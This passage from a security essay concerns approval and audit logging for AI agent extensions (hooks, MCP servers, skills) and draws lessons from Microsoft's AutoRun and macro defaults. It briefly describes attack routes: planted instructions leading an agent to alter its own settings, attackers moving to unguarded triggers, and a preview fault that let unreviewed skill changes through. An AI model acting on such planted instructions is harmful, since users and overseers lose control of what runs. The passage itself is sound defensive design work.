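| Content hash | A hash of the definition and every file approved with it, calculated from the copy about to run | Hash of the hook's definition and the version-checking script |
| Source | Where the extension came from, down to the exact version or commit | The weather repository, with the commit's identifier |
| Trigger | The event that caused the launch | Session start |
| Permissions | The files, network addresses and environment variables available, and whether a sandbox enforced the limits | Read two files, no network access, sandbox on |
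| Approver | The person or policy that allowed it, and whether the approval was for this exact item | The developer, for this exact hook |
| Time | When the approval was given, when it expires and when the code started | Approved at 9:02, expires in 90 days, started at 9:03 |
| Outcome | Whether the program started, failed or was refused, and how it ended | Started, finished without an error |

These fields closely match a general rule in NIST's Special Publication 800-53 that an audit record should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. The content hash and permissions are the main additions for agent extensions.

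Two proposals show how to make particular fields more exact. *Agent Authenticator* uses one flag to show that an agent acted within a general mandate and another to show that a human approved the specific action. An approver field needs the same distinction, since "approved" alone could refer to a careful review or to a folder that someone trusted a year earlier. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for agents that use each other's services, stores the hash of the policy an agent has accepted. Before a service lets the agent use a skill, it checks that the hash matches the current policy and that the agent's consent covers every clause. An activation record could likewise store the hash of the permission list.

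The record should contain the names of environment variables but not their values, which are often passwords. It should also include refused launches, because a series of them on many machines may be the first sign of an attack.

An extension with the user's rights could alter a log in the user's home folder. The agent program should therefore write each entry before the extension starts and send it to a place that the extension can't change. It can also link the entries. If *r*ₙ is the latest entry, the program calculates

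*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *h*ₙ₋₁ is the value for the entry before it. Changing or deleting an old entry then changes every later value. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest value has to be stored elsewhere.

Claude Code has a hook that can log changes to its settings, but Adi points out that the hook misses policy changes delivered by server or device management. Fogel recommends that security teams keep a list of every hook, MCP server and skill on their machines, and record who introduced each one. Activation records would produce most of that list automatically. They would not show everything an extension did after it started, so the operating system or sandbox would have to monitor that separately.

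### AutoRun and Office macros

Microsoft has twice turned off a widely used form of automatic execution, which gives some idea of what other platforms could expect if they did the same. Windows AutoRun could start a program from a USB drive when someone plugged the drive in, and worms such as Conficker used it to spread. Windows 7 removed this behaviour for USB drives in 2009. In February 2011, Microsoft began distributing the same change to Windows XP and Vista through automatic updates, leaving AutoRun in place for CDs and DVDs.

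That June, Microsoft reported that by May its malware removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections by AutoRun-abusing malware per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. Other security improvements may have contributed, but the drop was large and quick. Later malware such as Raspberry Robin still spread through USB drives, but the victim had to click a shortcut that looked like a folder.

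Office macros are small programs inside documents. For years, Office showed a warning with a button that enabled them, and attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to press it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. It paused the change in July after complaints from users and resumed it later that month.

The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of container files (such as disk images and compressed archives) and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Much of this change happened before the new default had reached most users, so attackers were partly preparing for it. Microsoft was also turning off an older type of macro at the time. Container files were attractive because Windows often failed to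 mark the documents inside them as coming from the internet, and Office blocked only marked files.

In both cases, a safer default protected people who would never have changed the setting themselves, and attackers moved to whatever the new rule didn't cover. Agent platforms should expect the same. After npm blocked install scripts by default, the ChainDrop worm could still spread through hooks and folder-open tasks. If a platform requires approval for hooks but not for MCP servers or environment settings, attackers can easily use those instead, so platforms should apply the same rule to every trigger.

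### Prompt fatigue and lost convenience

Seven decisions are more than one, and the risk of approval fatigue depends on how often approved items change. Suppose each of the five items in the weather project changes twice a year. That produces 10 prompts a year, and a developer with 20 similar projects would see

20 × 10 = 200

a year, or slightly less than one per working day. That may be tolerable if each prompt shows only what has changed. But if the hook's script changes every week, that one item produces about 50 prompts a year in a single project. A platform should measure these rates before it decides which files to cover.

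Prompts also have to show accurate information, however rarely they appear. *Harnessing Agent Skills* reports a fault in Hermes, an agent that asks users to approve changes to its skills. When a change replaced a skill's whole text, the preview failed and users had nothing to review, but Hermes still applied the change if they approved it.

Teams can reduce the number of prompts by sharing approvals. If 50 developers each review the same five items, they make 250 decisions, most of them probably hasty. One qualified reviewer could instead review the items carefully and publish the approved hashes in a list outside the repository. Each developer's agent would then start the approved items without prompting. New colleagues would still get a working setup immediately, which is the main benefit of project settings. Sharing approvals also makes the reviewer's account a valuable target, so the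 organization should require a second person to approve changes to the list.

Some convenience will still be lost. Developers who experiment with hooks will have to approve their own edits unless the platform copies direnv's edit command. An agent's edits should not count as the user's, because planted instructions can lead an agent to change its own settings. Some automated builds will fail until someone writes a policy for them, as happened with Gemini CLI's stricter rule. Microsoft's pause in 2022 shows that complaints about lost convenience can delay a security change even after a company has decided to make it. Clear messages would help. A developer who sees that the agent has blocked a particular server can fix the problem in seconds, but one who sees only that a tool is missing may turn the protection off.
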